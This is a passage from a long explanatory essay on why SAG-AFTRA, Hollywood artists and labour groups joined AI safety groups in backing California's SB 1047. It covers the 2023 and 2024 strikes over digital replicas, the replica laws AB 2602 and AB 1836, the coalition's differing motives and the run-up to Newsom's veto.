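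Ruffalo's video does not sound like a careful script from the bill's sponsors. The Daily Dot's *Hollywood calls on Newsom to sign latest California AI bill* (2024) reported that he said AI could aid "terrorist attacks", "steal jobs" and create deepfakes. The bill addressed only the first. An adviser who knew the text would have had good reason to cut the other two, because they invited the reply that SB 1047 would not help with either. He also told Newsom, "Don't bow to the billionaires," which was closer to the campaign's own message. The sponsors' website linked to an article about whether the governor would "cave to billionaire pressure".

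Others kept to general principles and said very little about what the bill required. Gordon-Levitt rewrote Silicon Valley's old slogan "move fast and break things" as "Move as fast as we can while being careful not to break anything." Hamill, who posted the day after the letter, wanted technology to serve people, "not the other way around". McKay, the director, urged Newsom to show that he would not cave to the big technology companies.

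The bill's opponents used entertainment too. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, released an AI-generated rock song with the line "veto the chains that hold us down".

Astin went into more detail than the others. On the afternoon of 24 September he published a personal letter he had just sent to Newsom, in which he mentioned his recent master's degree in public administration. He argued that California still needed SB 1047 despite the other AI bills because no other bill sought to regulate "the largest of the large language models and computer clusters" that giant technology companies used.

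Astin's reference to computer clusters suggests that he, or someone who helped him, knew the bill's text. Most public arguments about SB 1047 concerned the companies that trained models, but the bill also placed duties on anyone who operated a very large computing cluster, which it defined as one capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, a cluster of that size would take about 12 days to reach the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations. Its operator would have needed written policies for customers who used enough computing power to train a covered model, including a check on whether they intended to train one. Astin made one small error, because the bill applied to any kind of AI model above the thresholds, not only to language models.

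After the veto, the campaign's appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, asked supporters to say publicly why they were disappointed and to tag Newsom, so that politicians would consider the reaction when deciding on future bills. It listed posts to share as examples, starting with those by Gordon-Levitt and Ruffalo.

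## Why did performers care about a bill that did not mention them?

When SAG-AFTRA endorsed SB 1047, it had been fighting over AI for nearly two years, first with film studios and then with video game companies and legislators. Almost all of those fights were about who could copy a performer's face or voice, and at what price.

### How AI became a reason to strike

The union gave its first public presentation on AI in December 2022, at a film festival in Havana, according to a timeline on its website (SAG-AFTRA). In March 2023 it announced that digital replicas were a "mandatory subject of bargaining", meaning that companies would have to negotiate with the union before acquiring replica rights through individual performers' contracts.

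Four months later its film and television members went on strike against the studios and streaming services. The strike lasted 118 days, from July to November 2023. Pay from streaming was a large part of the dispute, but The Verge called AI perhaps the biggest obstacle to ending the strike.

The best-known argument was about background actors, or extras. Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, said the studios wanted to scan extras for one day's pay and use their likenesses indefinitely. The studios replied that they would use a scan only in the film they had hired the extra for, and that any other use would require new consent and payment. The Authors Guild's *SAG-AFTRA Agreement Establishes Important AI Safeguards* gives a third version, in which the studios offered half a day's pay and could also have trained AI on the scans.

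The contract that ended the strike allowed digital replicas under conditions that SAG-AFTRA's *Digital Replicas 101* explains to members. A producer needs the actor's consent and must first give a "reasonably specific description of the intended use". An actor who works on the film must sign or initial the consent clause separately, and a producer can't obtain blanket consent for future projects.

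Payment depends on how the producer made the replica. If an actor took part in making it and it appears in the film they were working on, the producer estimates how many days the actor would have needed to perform the scenes in person. The actor receives their usual daily rate or the union minimum, whichever is higher, for each day. An actor who earns $2,000 a day would get $8,000 for a replica that replaced four days of work, and usually residuals, which are later payments for reruns and streaming. There are exceptions, such as when the actor's existing fee would have covered the extra days. If a producer builds a replica from old material for a film the actor never worked on, the contract sets no minimum and the actor has to negotiate a price.

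Requiring consent protected performers less than it might seem. In *A.I. Consent* (2024), a bulletin for members, SAG-AFTRA was direct on whether a producer could refuse to hire someone who wouldn't agree to a replica: "The short answer is yes." A star can turn down a scan and keep the part, but an extra who needs the work may not have that choice.

The contract also allowed "synthetic performers", AI-generated characters that don't copy a recognisable person. Studios only had to notify the union and bargain over them. Axios' *Actors get AI compensation in historic contract* (2023) reported that Justine Bateman, an actor and filmmaker who had advised the union on AI during the talks, attacked the contract for accepting them at all. The next contract, which members ratified in June 2026, went further. According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including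 Merged Pension Plan*, producers stated that they did not intend to put synthetic performers in human roles unless this brought "significant additional value", which is still a loose test. Dalton's *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (2026) reported that more than 90% of voters approved the deal, but only about 19% of eligible members voted.

### The video game strike

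The union was on strike over AI again when it endorsed SB 1047. About 2,600 people did voice acting, motion capture and other work under its video game contract, which had expired in November 2022. They stopped work for the major game companies on 26 July 2024, after a year and a half of talks. Crabtree-Ireland accused the companies of wanting to stockpile performances and reuse them without informed consent or fair pay. One of the hardest questions was whether motion capture artists, whose movements animate a character but whose faces may never appear, counted as performers entitled to AI protections.

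The companies said the two sides had been "so close to a deal" when the union walked out, the Los Angeles Times reported. Smaller producers were more willing to settle, and by early September interim agreements covered 80 games. The strike ended in July 2025 with a contract that required consent and disclosure for replicas.

In late August, during this strike, game performers picketed Warner Bros. in Burbank, and SAG-AFTRA called AI an "existential threat". The union meant a threat to its members' livelihoods, while AI safety groups use the same phrase for human extinction. The legislature passed AB 2602 and SB 1047 that same week. SAG-AFTRA's letter to Newsom about SB 1047 came in the seventh week of the strike. On 24 September, the day of the artists' letter, the union extended the strike to the game League of Legends.

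### AB 2602 and AB 1836

A union contract binds only the companies that sign it, so SAG-AFTRA also wanted laws, and called the combination a "mosaic of protections in law and contract" (SAG-AFTRA). It sponsored both of California's 2024 replica bills, which Newsom signed on 17 September.

AB 2602 deals with contracts. As the staff analysis in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2602 (Kalra)* (2024) explains, it makes a replica clause unenforceable if all of these are true:

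- the clause allows a replica to do work that the person would otherwise have done in person;
- it lacks a reasonably specific description of how the company will use the replica;
- the person had neither a lawyer who negotiated the replica rights nor a union whose contract covers replicas.

A clause fails only if all the conditions are met, so a company can save it by describing the uses properly, even if the actor signed without a lawyer or union. SAG-AFTRA's announcement of the signing described a stricter law, under which a clause needed both a specific description of the uses and a lawyer or union representing the actor (SAG-AFTRA). The Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, read the enacted version the same way as the Senate staff. Even a vague clause can survive if the use fits the rest of the contract and the character of the original performance.

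AB 1836 covers digital replicas of people who have died. California already let the heirs of well-known people control the use of the dead person's voice and likeness in advertising and merchandise for 70 years after the death. The bill extended that control to digital replicas in films, television programs and recordings. Anyone who makes or distributes such a replica without consent owes the rights holder $10,000 or the actual damages, whichever is greater. There are exceptions for uses such as news, parody and documentaries.

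Both laws cover any "highly realistic" copy that is "readily identifiable" as a particular person, according to *New California AI Laws Protect Against Unauthorized Use of AI Replicas*, a summary by the law firm Cozen O'Connor. Earlier drafts covered only copies that an ordinary person could not readily tell from the original.

No group had registered opposition to AB 2602 when Senate staff wrote their analysis in July. AB 1836, which concerned dead actors, did have opponents. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1836 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024) lists among them CalChamber, the technology group TechNet and the Motion Picture Association, which represents the big studios and feared lawsuits against films about real people. CCIA, a technology trade association, and its allies argued in their *Joint Letter for CA AB 1836 Oppose* (2024) that responsibility for harm might lie with an AI system's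 developer, the company that applied it or the user, depending on the circumstances. SAG-AFTRA had therefore already heard this argument when CalChamber and other trade groups made a similar objection to SB 1047.

### One cloned voice under three bills

A voice actor in Los Angeles might hear herself in an advertisement she never recorded, because the advertiser trained an AI tool on her old audiobooks without asking her.

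If she never had a contract with the advertiser, AB 2602 does not help her, because there is no clause to invalidate. If she once signed a clause, without a lawyer or union representing her, that gave the company her voice for any purpose forever, AB 2602 could stop the company from relying on it to replace her, but would not award her money. AB 1836 does not help her while she is alive.

Her best claim would come from a much older law, section 3344 of the Civil Code, which forbids knowingly using a person's voice to advertise or sell things without consent. She could recover her losses or $750, whichever is greater, plus any profits the advertiser made from her voice that were not already counted in her losses. If she lost a $5,000 fee and the advertiser made a further $20,000, she would get $25,000.

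In 2024 the section did not say whether an AI copy counted as her "voice". The legislature did not settle that until SB 1111, which Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1111* (2026) also gives a company two business days to comply with a court order to take the copy down. SB 683, another law the union supported, dealt with removal orders, and Newsom signed it in October 2025 (TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Praises Governor Newsom for Taking Action 'Against AI Abuse'*).

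| What happens to her voice | AB 2602 | AB 1836 | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company uses it under a vague clause she signed alone | Can void the clause | Nothing | Nothing |
| A stranger clones it for an advertisement | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| A studio clones it for a film after her death, without her heirs' consent | Nothing, unless she had signed a replica clause | At least $10,000 for the rights holder | Nothing |

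SB 1047 would not have helped in any of these cases. One stolen voice is far below the bill's threshold for harm, and the tool that copied it probably cost too little to train to be covered. The actor also could not have sued under the bill.

### The "canaries" argument

Jason George, an actor on *Grey's Anatomy* and a member of SAG-AFTRA's national board, explained performers' support for the bill to The Verge by saying, "We're the canaries in the coal mine." George had been on the union's negotiating team in 2023, and he thought the strike had made members "very acutely aware" of how much AI would change. He said he was not afraid of AI but wanted guardrails on it.

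A canary was useful to miners because the gas that killed the bird would soon have killed them too. George's comparison therefore depends on two claims, that AI hurt performers early and that it will hurt everyone else in the same way.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis, *SB 1111 (Ashby)* (2026), describes how people who made deepfake pornography mostly targeted celebrities at first, before free models and cheap apps made the technology available to anyone. In February 2024, students at a California middle school passed around fake nude images of 16 eighth-graders. Early in 2024, a company in Hong Kong also lost $25.6 million after an employee joined a video call on which every other participant was a deepfake.

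The comparison works less well for SB 1047, because a biological weapon is not a later stage of a cloned voice.

George also made an argument that did not depend on performers' experience. He likened Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI, to J. Robert Oppenheimer as Christopher Nolan's film portrays him, a scientist anguished by what he helped build. This appeal to expert opinion suits SB 1047 better than the canary comparison does.

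Other union leaders spoke in more general terms. Joely Fisher wanted Newsom to sign the bill "for humanity and his legacy". When Newsom signed the replica laws, Fran Drescher had said that AI threatened workers in every industry and that society should adopt technology only with "extreme caution" (SAG-AFTRA). Zeke Alton, a voice performer and union member, told the public radio station WRVO (2024) that AI laws were urgent because legislation takes time while technology "matures exponentially". His point was about AI law in general, but it applies with more force to disasters, because legislating afterwards would be too late.

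### Was SB 1047 the union's first step outside its own field?

The Verge wrote that SAG-AFTRA had never before "thrown its weight behind" an AI bill that was not directly related to its industry. It counted 18 other bills on the union's list of AI legislation and described them as mainly about entertainment. The list, *GAPP AI Bills Report* (2024), comes from the union's government affairs staff. The 20 August edition has 19 entries, counting House and Senate versions separately, and does not include SB 1047.

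| Main subject | Entries on 20 August 2024 |
|---|---|
| Rights over a person's voice and likeness | 10 |
| Labels and notices for AI-generated content | 3 |
| Sexual deepfakes of real people | 2 |
| Disclosure of AI training data | 2 |
| AI-generated child sexual abuse material | 1 |
| Film tax credits and jobs lost to AI | 1 |

The Verge was right about the general pattern. The NO FAKES Act, a bill in Congress that SAG-AFTRA had drafted with the recording industry and the studios, would have created a national right over digital replicas. New York's tax credit bill would have denied public money to productions that replaced workers with AI.

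But some entries had little to do with entertainment. AB 1831 banned AI-generated child sexual abuse material in California. The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act would have required the Federal Trade Commission to set standards for what companies publish about the data and algorithms behind large general models. Actors and writers wanted to know whether their work was in that data, but the bill applied to AI developers of every kind.

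The union had also signed *Disrupting the Deepfake Supply Chain*, an open letter that called for software developers to prevent their products from making harmful deepfakes, and to be liable if their safeguards were too easy to get around. SAG-AFTRA had therefore accepted, before it endorsed SB 1047, that developers should be responsible for some of what their users do. The bill applied much the same principle to a different danger.

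The Verge's claim is too broad if it means that SAG-AFTRA had supported only entertainment bills. It is more accurate as a claim about effort. Listing a bill takes a union little effort, but for SB 1047 SAG-AFTRA wrote to the governor and its leaders campaigned in public. SB 1047 was also the only bill on any of these lists that was about mass casualties. By 2 December it had its own entry in SAG-AFTRA's *GAPP AI Bills Report* (2024), where staff wrote that it was meant to "help manage the risks associated with powerful AI models" and did not mention performers.

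### Knowledge of the danger, or distrust of the companies?

The case for SB 1047 held only if large AI models could contribute to a disaster and their developers were unlikely to take enough care without a law. Performers' experience could in principle be evidence for either condition.

The best argument that performers learned something about the danger itself from their experience with AI is that they had watched a difficult skill quickly become easy. In 2016, putting the late Peter Cushing into a *Star Wars* film took a professional effects team and motion capture of another actor. By 2024, a teenager could make a convincing fake of a classmate with an app. Many people who worry about AI and biological weapons fear the same change, in which one person with bad intentions can do work that once needed trained specialists.

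Software alone can make a fake image, but someone who wants a biological weapon still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, however good the AI's instructions are. Performers had no special knowledge of those obstacles, so their experience with fake images is at most a reason to take the experts' warnings seriously.

The argument from distrust requires less of performers. Whether a company will restrain itself when restraint costs money depends on its incentives, and a union that had gone on strike for 118 days, partly to get consent rules in writing, had experience with those. Performers had also learned that remedies tend to come after the harm. The voice actor in the example can sue the advertiser only after the advertisement exists. SB 1047, by contrast, would have required safeguards before a model's release.

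Even so, SAG-AFTRA had fought hardest against studios and game publishers, which use AI, rather than the developers that SB 1047 would have regulated. Its dealings with AI companies were more mixed. Scarlett Johansson's dispute with OpenAI, which was accused of imitating her voice for ChatGPT, was a reason for suspicion. But OpenAI supported the NO FAKES Act, and in 2024 the union signed agreements with the AI voice companies Replica Studios, Narrativ and Ethovox that let members license their voices (SAG-AFTRA).

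Distrust is still the better explanation of what performers' experience added to their support. It gave them a reason to want binding rules for AI companies, but they had to rely on people like Hinton for reasons to choose this bill over one about training data or deepfakes. The comedian Adam Conover came closest to giving this explanation in his video for the bill. He dismissed much of the talk about a "robot uprising" as marketing, but said the billionaires who ran the industry were causing real risks and not doing enough to prevent them.

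## Did unions, artists and AI safety groups want the same thing?

Unions, artists and AI safety groups all wanted Newsom to sign SB 1047, but not always for the same reasons. An alliance like this could have formed in four ways. Unions and performers might have come to share the AI safety groups' fear of a catastrophe. All of them might have distrusted powerful AI companies. The two sides might have agreed to back each other's bills. Or actors and unions might have joined because signing a letter would please some allies and lose them nothing.

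These explanations can overlap, but they predict different things:

| Explanation | Words | Effort | Help in return | After a defeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fear of catastrophe | Specific disasters, even in unscripted remarks | High, though members gain nothing directly | None needed | Return for the next bill on catastrophic risk |
| Shared distrust of AI companies | Profits, billionaires, failed self-regulation | Highest when the companies fight hardest | None needed | Support many kinds of bill that bind AI companies |
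| Exchange of support | The partner's own arguments | Similar on both sides | AI safety groups back union bills | Continue while both sides gain |
| Cheap alliance | Brief or general | A name on a list or a short letter | None expected | Drop out once support costs something |

The last column depends on what the groups did from 2025 onwards. The record of 2024 is enough to test the others.

### Catastrophe, jobs and corporate power

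The main supporters put the weight in different places, judging by the statements that they or the press published:

| Supporter | Catastrophe | Jobs | Power of AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund, on the veto | Main argument | None | None |
| Encode Justice, on the veto | Main argument | None | None |
| Economic Security California Action, on the veto | Brief | None | Main argument |
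| SAG-AFTRA's letter | Main argument, with deepfakes as supporting evidence | None | None |
| The artists' letter | Main argument | None | Strong |
| Mark Ruffalo's video | Terrorist attacks | Stolen jobs | "Billionaires" |
| Adam Conover's video | "Real risks", but no robot uprising | None | Main argument |

The three sponsors differed even in their joint press release on the veto. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund called the veto a dangerous gamble with public safety because catastrophic threats might develop quickly. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice warned of AI systems that could shut down the power grid, disrupt the financial system or create biological weapons. Teri Olle, director of Economic Security California Action, blamed the "enduring power and influence of the deep pocketed tech industry".

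Hardly anyone in the coalition supporting SB 1047 mentioned jobs. This is surprising because the coalition included five labor organizations, and jobs were central to labor's own writing about AI. Arguing in April for AB 2602, the digital replica bill, the Labor Federation told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that workers and their unions needed a voice in how employers used AI. Otherwise, it wrote, technology would "rapidly worsen the exploitation of workers and the elimination of jobs". It added that other industries could use the bill's approach. No union is on record making a similar argument for SB 1047, so there is little sign that labor saw it as a way to protect jobs.

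Most of the formal statements in the table put catastrophe first, but that may not mean the groups shared a fear of it. A lobbyist who asks a governor to sign a bill will normally describe what the bill does, so SAG-AFTRA's lobbyist would have had to mention cyberattacks and biological weapons whether or not anyone in the union worried about them.

Supporters' less formal remarks are better evidence of what they wanted, and more of those remarks were about the companies. The director Adam McKay complained that "massive for-profit tech companies" were deploying advanced AI with very little government oversight. Joely Fisher of SAG-AFTRA told The Verge that guardrails on "Big Tech" would not stifle innovation. In a written statement to the Los Angeles Times, Ruffalo asked only for "a modicum of oversight" before harm was done.

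Some of this language may have come from the campaign. In *Help spread the word!*, an appeal to influencers, the sponsors offered scripts and blamed pressure from Andreessen Horowitz, Meta and OpenAI. So the AI safety groups also used the argument about corporate power, at least when they and Economic Security California Action addressed creators together. The remarks least likely to be scripted are those no sponsor would have wanted, such as Ruffalo's complaint about stolen jobs or Conover's mockery of the robot uprising. Both men also attacked billionaires.

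Several allies expressed both fear and distrust by comparing AI with social media. The National Organization for Women and Fund Her made the comparison in their letters to Newsom. Fund Her's president, Valerie McGinty, told The Verge that her group did not want to be "stuck playing catch up again". ParentsTogether Action (2024), a parents' advocacy group, wrote to Newsom that families were always catching up with threats like social media, and that a handful of companies were now building AI that experts thought could endanger society. In a June statement from Economic Security Project Action (2024), Olle had cited the history of the internet and social media as evidence that the industry would not regulate itself.

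The comparison and performers' own experience with AI were both reasons to distrust the companies and legislate early, but neither was evidence of how likely a disaster was.

### Adam Conover, who did not believe in the robot uprising

Conover's support is the strongest evidence that the bill's backers did not all share the same fear. He called himself a big critic of AI and dismissed much of the talk about a robot uprising as "fluff and BS and marketing", yet he made a video for the bill. Its other backers included people who thought AI might one day escape human control.

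Conover could reject the most dramatic prediction about AI and still agree with the sponsors about the bill. Two of the critical harms it named, mass-casualty weapons and cyberattacks, could be caused by a person misusing AI, without a machine rebelling. The sponsors did not ask supporters to believe that AI would cause human extinction either. In *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, Olle, Senator Wiener and Sneha Revanur, the founder of Encode Justice, all told Lovely (2024) that they were much more focused on catastrophes short of extinction.

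It is less clear which risks he had in mind, because in the passage The Verge quoted he mentioned only "real risks". He may have meant biological weapons, or he may have meant deepfakes and lost work, which SB 1047 did not cover. Distrust of the companies explains his support in either case, but a fear shared with AI safety groups explains it only if he meant disasters.

His word "marketing" points to an older suspicion on the left that people who warned about powerful AI were helping the companies by making their products sound impressive. Scott Alexander, a blogger sympathetic to the AI safety groups, discussed this in Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047: Our Side of the Story* (2024). He had assumed the accusation was just an insult, but began to wonder whether critics really believed it, and whether it had kept them from working with people like him. SB 1047 gave those critics a reason to reconsider,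 because AI safety groups were now openly fighting OpenAI, Google and Meta over a law that carried fines.

### How much did each group put in?

Some supporters did much more than others. The sponsors helped draft the bill, testified for it and ran a campaign in September. SEIU California stated its position at two hearings, while the Iron Workers, the Labor Federation and the UFCW appear only on lists of supporters. On this evidence, the best explanation for those four labor groups' support is that it was an easy way to help allies, though they may have cared more about the bill than the record shows.

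SAG-AFTRA did more. It sent Newsom a letter, and its leaders campaigned publicly. It also took a small political risk, because when it sent the letter on 9 September, Newsom had not yet signed its two priorities, AB 2602 and AB 1836, and the union was asking him to sign a third, much more controversial bill.

The risk to SAG-AFTRA was probably small, since Newsom was unlikely to punish a popular union over one letter. The union had less to lose by the time of the biggest celebrity push on 24 September, because he had signed both replica bills a week earlier. Still, if SAG-AFTRA had only wanted convenient allies, it would have been easier to stay silent, as the other Hollywood unions did. Instead, it opposed OpenAI on SB 1047 while the two were on the same side over the NO FAKES Act, the federal bill on digital replicas.

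Signing a letter took individual artists almost no effort, and recording a video took only a little more time. Some risked a little goodwill with Governor Gavin Newsom, a politician they liked. J.J. Abrams had given $32,400 to Newsom's 2022 campaign, and Jason George of SAG-AFTRA's board called himself "a huge Gavin Newsom fan". These actions don't show whether the artists were motivated by fear or distrust, since either could lead someone to record a video.

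### Did AI safety groups help the unions in return?

AB 2602 is a good place to look for signs that unions and AI safety groups traded support, because SAG-AFTRA and the Labor Federation sponsored it together. The Assembly privacy committee's April analysis lists seven supporters, made up of the two sponsors, four music groups and Oakland Privacy. When the California Senate Judiciary Committee considered the bill in July, the five listed supporters were SAG-AFTRA, the Concept Art Association, the Los Angeles County Democratic Party, Oakland Privacy and the Recording Industry Association of America. No AI safety group is on either list.

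Sponsors of SB 1047 were testifying to the Assembly Judiciary Committee on 2 July, the same day as the Senate hearing on AB 2602. They could have registered support for AB 2602 with a short letter. Their absence from its list of supporters is only weak evidence against a formal exchange of support, because by July nobody was registered against the bill and SAG-AFTRA hardly needed the help.

AI safety groups helped campaign against deepfakes before SAG-AFTRA endorsed SB 1047. In February 2024 the Future of Life Institute, which would later testify for the bill, launched a campaign to ban deepfakes. The institute's *Combatting Deepfakes* lists among the campaign's supporters SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women, Encode Justice, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Stuart Russell directs. All of these groups, or their leaders, later supported SB 1047. The Center for AI Safety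 helped prepare or promote an open letter on deepfakes that same month, according to PR Newswire's *More than 300 international experts release open letter*.

Like the backers of SB 1047, the deepfake campaigners wanted AI developers held responsible for some of what other people did with their models. When Annie Lennox and the Artist Rights Alliance joined the campaign in August, Lennox said that "we need to hold the tech companies whose AI models enable this harm accountable", as Cumming (2024) reported for the institute. In April, one of the institute's policy staff had published an article arguing that a convincing deepfake could set off a global catastrophe.

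This could be an exchange in which the AI safety groups helped first. A simpler reading is that the groups met through a shared concern and already knew whom to call in September. Encode kept working on deepfakes after the veto, which is hard to explain as an exchange for support of a bill that had already failed. It coordinated a campaign for the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a federal bill against publishing intimate images without consent, which had just passed the Senate. It also published a letter supporting the DEFIANCE Act, a related bill.

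Evidence that SB 1047's sponsors helped unions with workplace bills is harder to find. The sponsors' veto-day statements do not mention driverless trucks, call centers or grocery stores, the subjects of three of the Labor Federation's priority bills. SB 1047 itself offered unions a probable place in the unfunded consortium for CalCompute, the public computing cluster. That would have been a weak reason to endorse the bill, and SEIU had registered support before legislators added that provision.

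The Labor Federation may have backed SB 1047 out of loyalty to SAG-AFTRA, an allied union. It co-sponsored AB 2602 and supported AB 1836, and its name appears among SB 1047's backers only after SAG-AFTRA had written to Newsom. Loyalty would explain why the federation gave no reasons of its own, but no document confirms that motive.

### Economic Security California and the other go-betweens

Economic Security California Action was unlike the other two sponsors. Alexander called it a generic progressive nonprofit and joked that it "isn't part of our conspiracy". He said it came up with CalCompute, and that "apparently someone made some kind of deal" to combine what it wanted with what the AI safety groups wanted. He relied on anonymous sources and didn't know the details. But the bill combined the two from the start, so this is the best evidence of an exchange anywhere in the coalition, and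 it did not involve a union.

The organisation argued both that the largest models might cause a disaster and that a few companies controlled the technology and the computing power needed to build it, two claims that otherwise had little to do with each other. Olle asked, "Who decides?" and told Lovely that the people setting safety standards for AI were so few that they could "fit in a minivan". People could object to that even if they had never thought about biological weapons.

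Supporters' practical argument for the bill was CalCompute, its plan for public computing. In a statement from Economic Security California Action (2024) when the Senate passed the bill in May, Olle said it would help steer technology toward serving the public and not just "a few powerful tech companies". After the veto, she regretted the lost chance to widen access to AI. ParentsTogether Action also told Newsom that public computing would help AI benefit everyone, "not just commercial interests". The provisions that mentioned unions were also in the CalCompute part of the bill, so a labor leader would have found more of interest there than in the safety protocols.

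There is little evidence that Economic Security California Action brought in the unions. The group's language resembles the artists' lines about Silicon Valley giants, but complaints about technology billionaires were common in 2024, and the artists could have arrived at them on their own. In the only account of who recruited the performers, Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who opposed the bill, credits Encode Justice (*What Comes After SB 1047?*, Hyperdimensional, 2024). Encode was a natural link because it had worked with SAG-AFTRA on deepfakes and was one of the bill's sponsors.

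A few people had ties to both Hollywood and AI safety. Alexander described Joseph Gordon-Levitt as a long-time effective altruist. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, and it supplied much of the early money and talent for AI safety. Gordon-Levitt's wife, Tasha McCauley, was one of the OpenAI board members who voted to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. McKay had directed *Don't Look Up*, a comedy about people who ignore a comet heading for Earth, which AI safety advocates liked as a metaphor for their own situation. Gordon-Levitt is the best example of an artist who probably shared the sponsors' fear before they asked for help, but he is unusual, so little can be inferred from his background about the other signatories.

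### Does catastrophic risk distract from present harms?

Critics of AI safety groups worry that if lawmakers and the public focus on disasters that may never happen, they will give less attention to people whom AI is already hurting. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, wrote in 2025 that AI safety debates often favored "abstract future scenarios" over present harms to marginalized communities, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026). Representative Zoe Lofgren criticized SB 1047 itself as "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks".

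Wiener argued that one bill did not have to address every problem. Speaking about SB 53 in a 2025 interview, *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*, he listed algorithmic discrimination, job losses, deepfakes and scams as real problems that other bills addressed, while his own covered one category of risk.

The 2024 session mostly supports his view. By Newsom's count, he signed 17 other AI bills, including both of SAG-AFTRA's. The union had got those two through the legislature before it took up SB 1047, so SB 1047 did not delay them. Some of the celebrities had the opposite fear, that Newsom would use the replica laws as cover for vetoing SB 1047, the "big one".

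Garrison Lovely, who had interviewed the sponsors, gave a broader answer in an article for the socialist magazine *Jacobin* that Alexander quoted. He accepted that there were real trade-offs between addressing immediate harms and speculative ones. But he argued that the underlying conflict was between trillion-dollar companies seeking profit and civil society groups trying to restrain them, or "capitalism versus humanity". On this view, a performer and an AI safety researcher had the same opponent, even if they worried about different things.

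Groups with a shared opponent can still need different remedies. A safety protocol for the largest models does not help a voice actor whose clone appears in an advertisement, however much she dislikes the companies that make them. Lovely's argument is a good reason for groups to support each other's bills. The AI safety groups had done this for deepfake legislation but apparently not for AB 2602, so a union had some reason to ask what it was getting in return for supporting SB 1047.

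Nathan Robinson, the editor of *Current Affairs*, another socialist magazine, once shared the distraction objection. He thought most claims about AI were hype and that known problems such as climate change should come first. He changed his mind after using AI and finding it far more capable than he expected. He came to list both engineered viruses and deepfake pornography among the industry's dangers, and no longer saw the two kinds of harm as competing concerns.

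Some people in AI safety have the reverse worry, that popular concerns will crowd out catastrophic risk. The commentator Anton Leicht told Transformer that he opposed building a mass movement, partly because a coalition that tries to address everyone's complaints may drop the most serious danger. After the SB 1047 veto, Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast popular with effective altruists, had asked on X whether people worried about AI extinction should join a "popular front" for one large bill that also covered the concerns of unions and actors. Neither side had to make this choice in 2024, because SB 1047 remained almost entirely focused on catastrophic risk.

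### Did the celebrities understand what they were supporting?

Ball thought unions, artists and AI safety groups wanted different things. He wrote that the actors Encode Justice had recruited "did not know much about catastrophic risk" and that some dismissed the possibility. In his view, they simply disliked AI and would support anything that hurt it. He warned AI safety groups against an "unholy alliance" with unions and other critics of technology. He thought it would turn a movement mostly optimistic about science into a general campaign against AI.

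This is partly right. Conover dismissed the most extreme version of the risk, and Ruffalo also warned of stolen jobs and deepfakes, which SB 1047 did not cover. The sponsors were offering draft scripts to people who might not have read any of the bill. More than 125 people signed the letter, so some must have known very little about the bill.

The supporters' replies show that some of them knew what was in the bill. Astin's letter referred to its rules on computing clusters, which even professional commentators often missed. An anonymous source close to the campaign told The Verge that many signatories had read the whole bill. Ball named no one and gave no evidence for his claim about what the actors knew.

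McGinty told The Verge that people should listen to the experts, who she said cared more about the public's wellbeing than technology executives who were "skimping on AI safety". Her reply did not depend on how much anyone had read. Most citizens support rules on drugs or aircraft without understanding chemistry or engineering, and they decide which experts to trust. An actor who followed Hinton and Bengio was doing the same. But experts disagreed about SB 1047, so even people who deferred to them had to judge which ones to trust. Many artists seem to have decided by looking at who had money at stake.

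Ball's claim that the performers liked anything that "hurts AI" is less convincing, although Alexander, on the other side of the debate, said something similar. Alexander thought SAG-AFTRA's letter made the union sound worried about copied voices and stolen jobs, and willing to support almost any bill against AI. The published passages of the letter mention stolen likenesses but not jobs, and they describe the disasters that the bill covered. The artists wrote that they believed in AI's "dazzling potential" for good. SAG-AFTRA was signing deals that let AI companies license its members' voices. Its general counsel also praised SB 1047 for targeting only the most powerful and expensive systems, a limit that a union trying to hurt AI in general would not have welcomed.

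## Did the endorsements influence Governor Newsom?

The endorsements did not persuade Newsom to sign SB 1047, and no public evidence shows that they came close. He had voiced doubts about the bill a week before the artists' letter. It is harder to tell whether the endorsements had a smaller effect, for example on his promise to keep working on AI safety.

| Date in September 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
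| 9 | SB 1047 reaches Newsom, and SAG-AFTRA asks him to sign it |
| 16 or 17 | He signs the two digital replica bills at SAG-AFTRA's headquarters |
| 17 | He announces the replica laws, then expresses doubts about SB 1047 at the Dreamforce conference |
| 24 | The artists publish their letter, and a spokesperson tells the press that the bill "will be evaluated on its merits" |
| 28 | His veto of the driverless truck bill becomes public |
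| 29 | He vetoes SB 1047 |
| 30 | Deadline for signing or vetoing bills |

### The signing ceremony and Dreamforce

Sources differ by a day on when the signing ceremony took place. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Newsom signs bills offering AI protections for actors* (2024) gives Tuesday 17 September, while RightsTech's *Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs AI Bills Backed by SAG-AFTRA* (2024) gives the day before. Monday seems more likely, because Newsom was in Los Angeles that day to sign another bill. On Tuesday, the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs bills to combat deepfake election content* (2024) stated only that he had "announced signing" the replica laws. In either case, the public heard about it on Tuesday.

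The ceremony helped both Newsom and the union politically. Newsom appeared in a video with Fran Drescher, SAG-AFTRA's president, and promised that nobody would sign away their likeness to "unscrupulous people without representation or union advocacy". According to SAG-AFTRA, its chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, said Joely Fisher's outreach to the governor's office had been important in getting the bills approved. The union therefore had access to Newsom's staff and believed it had recently used that access successfully.

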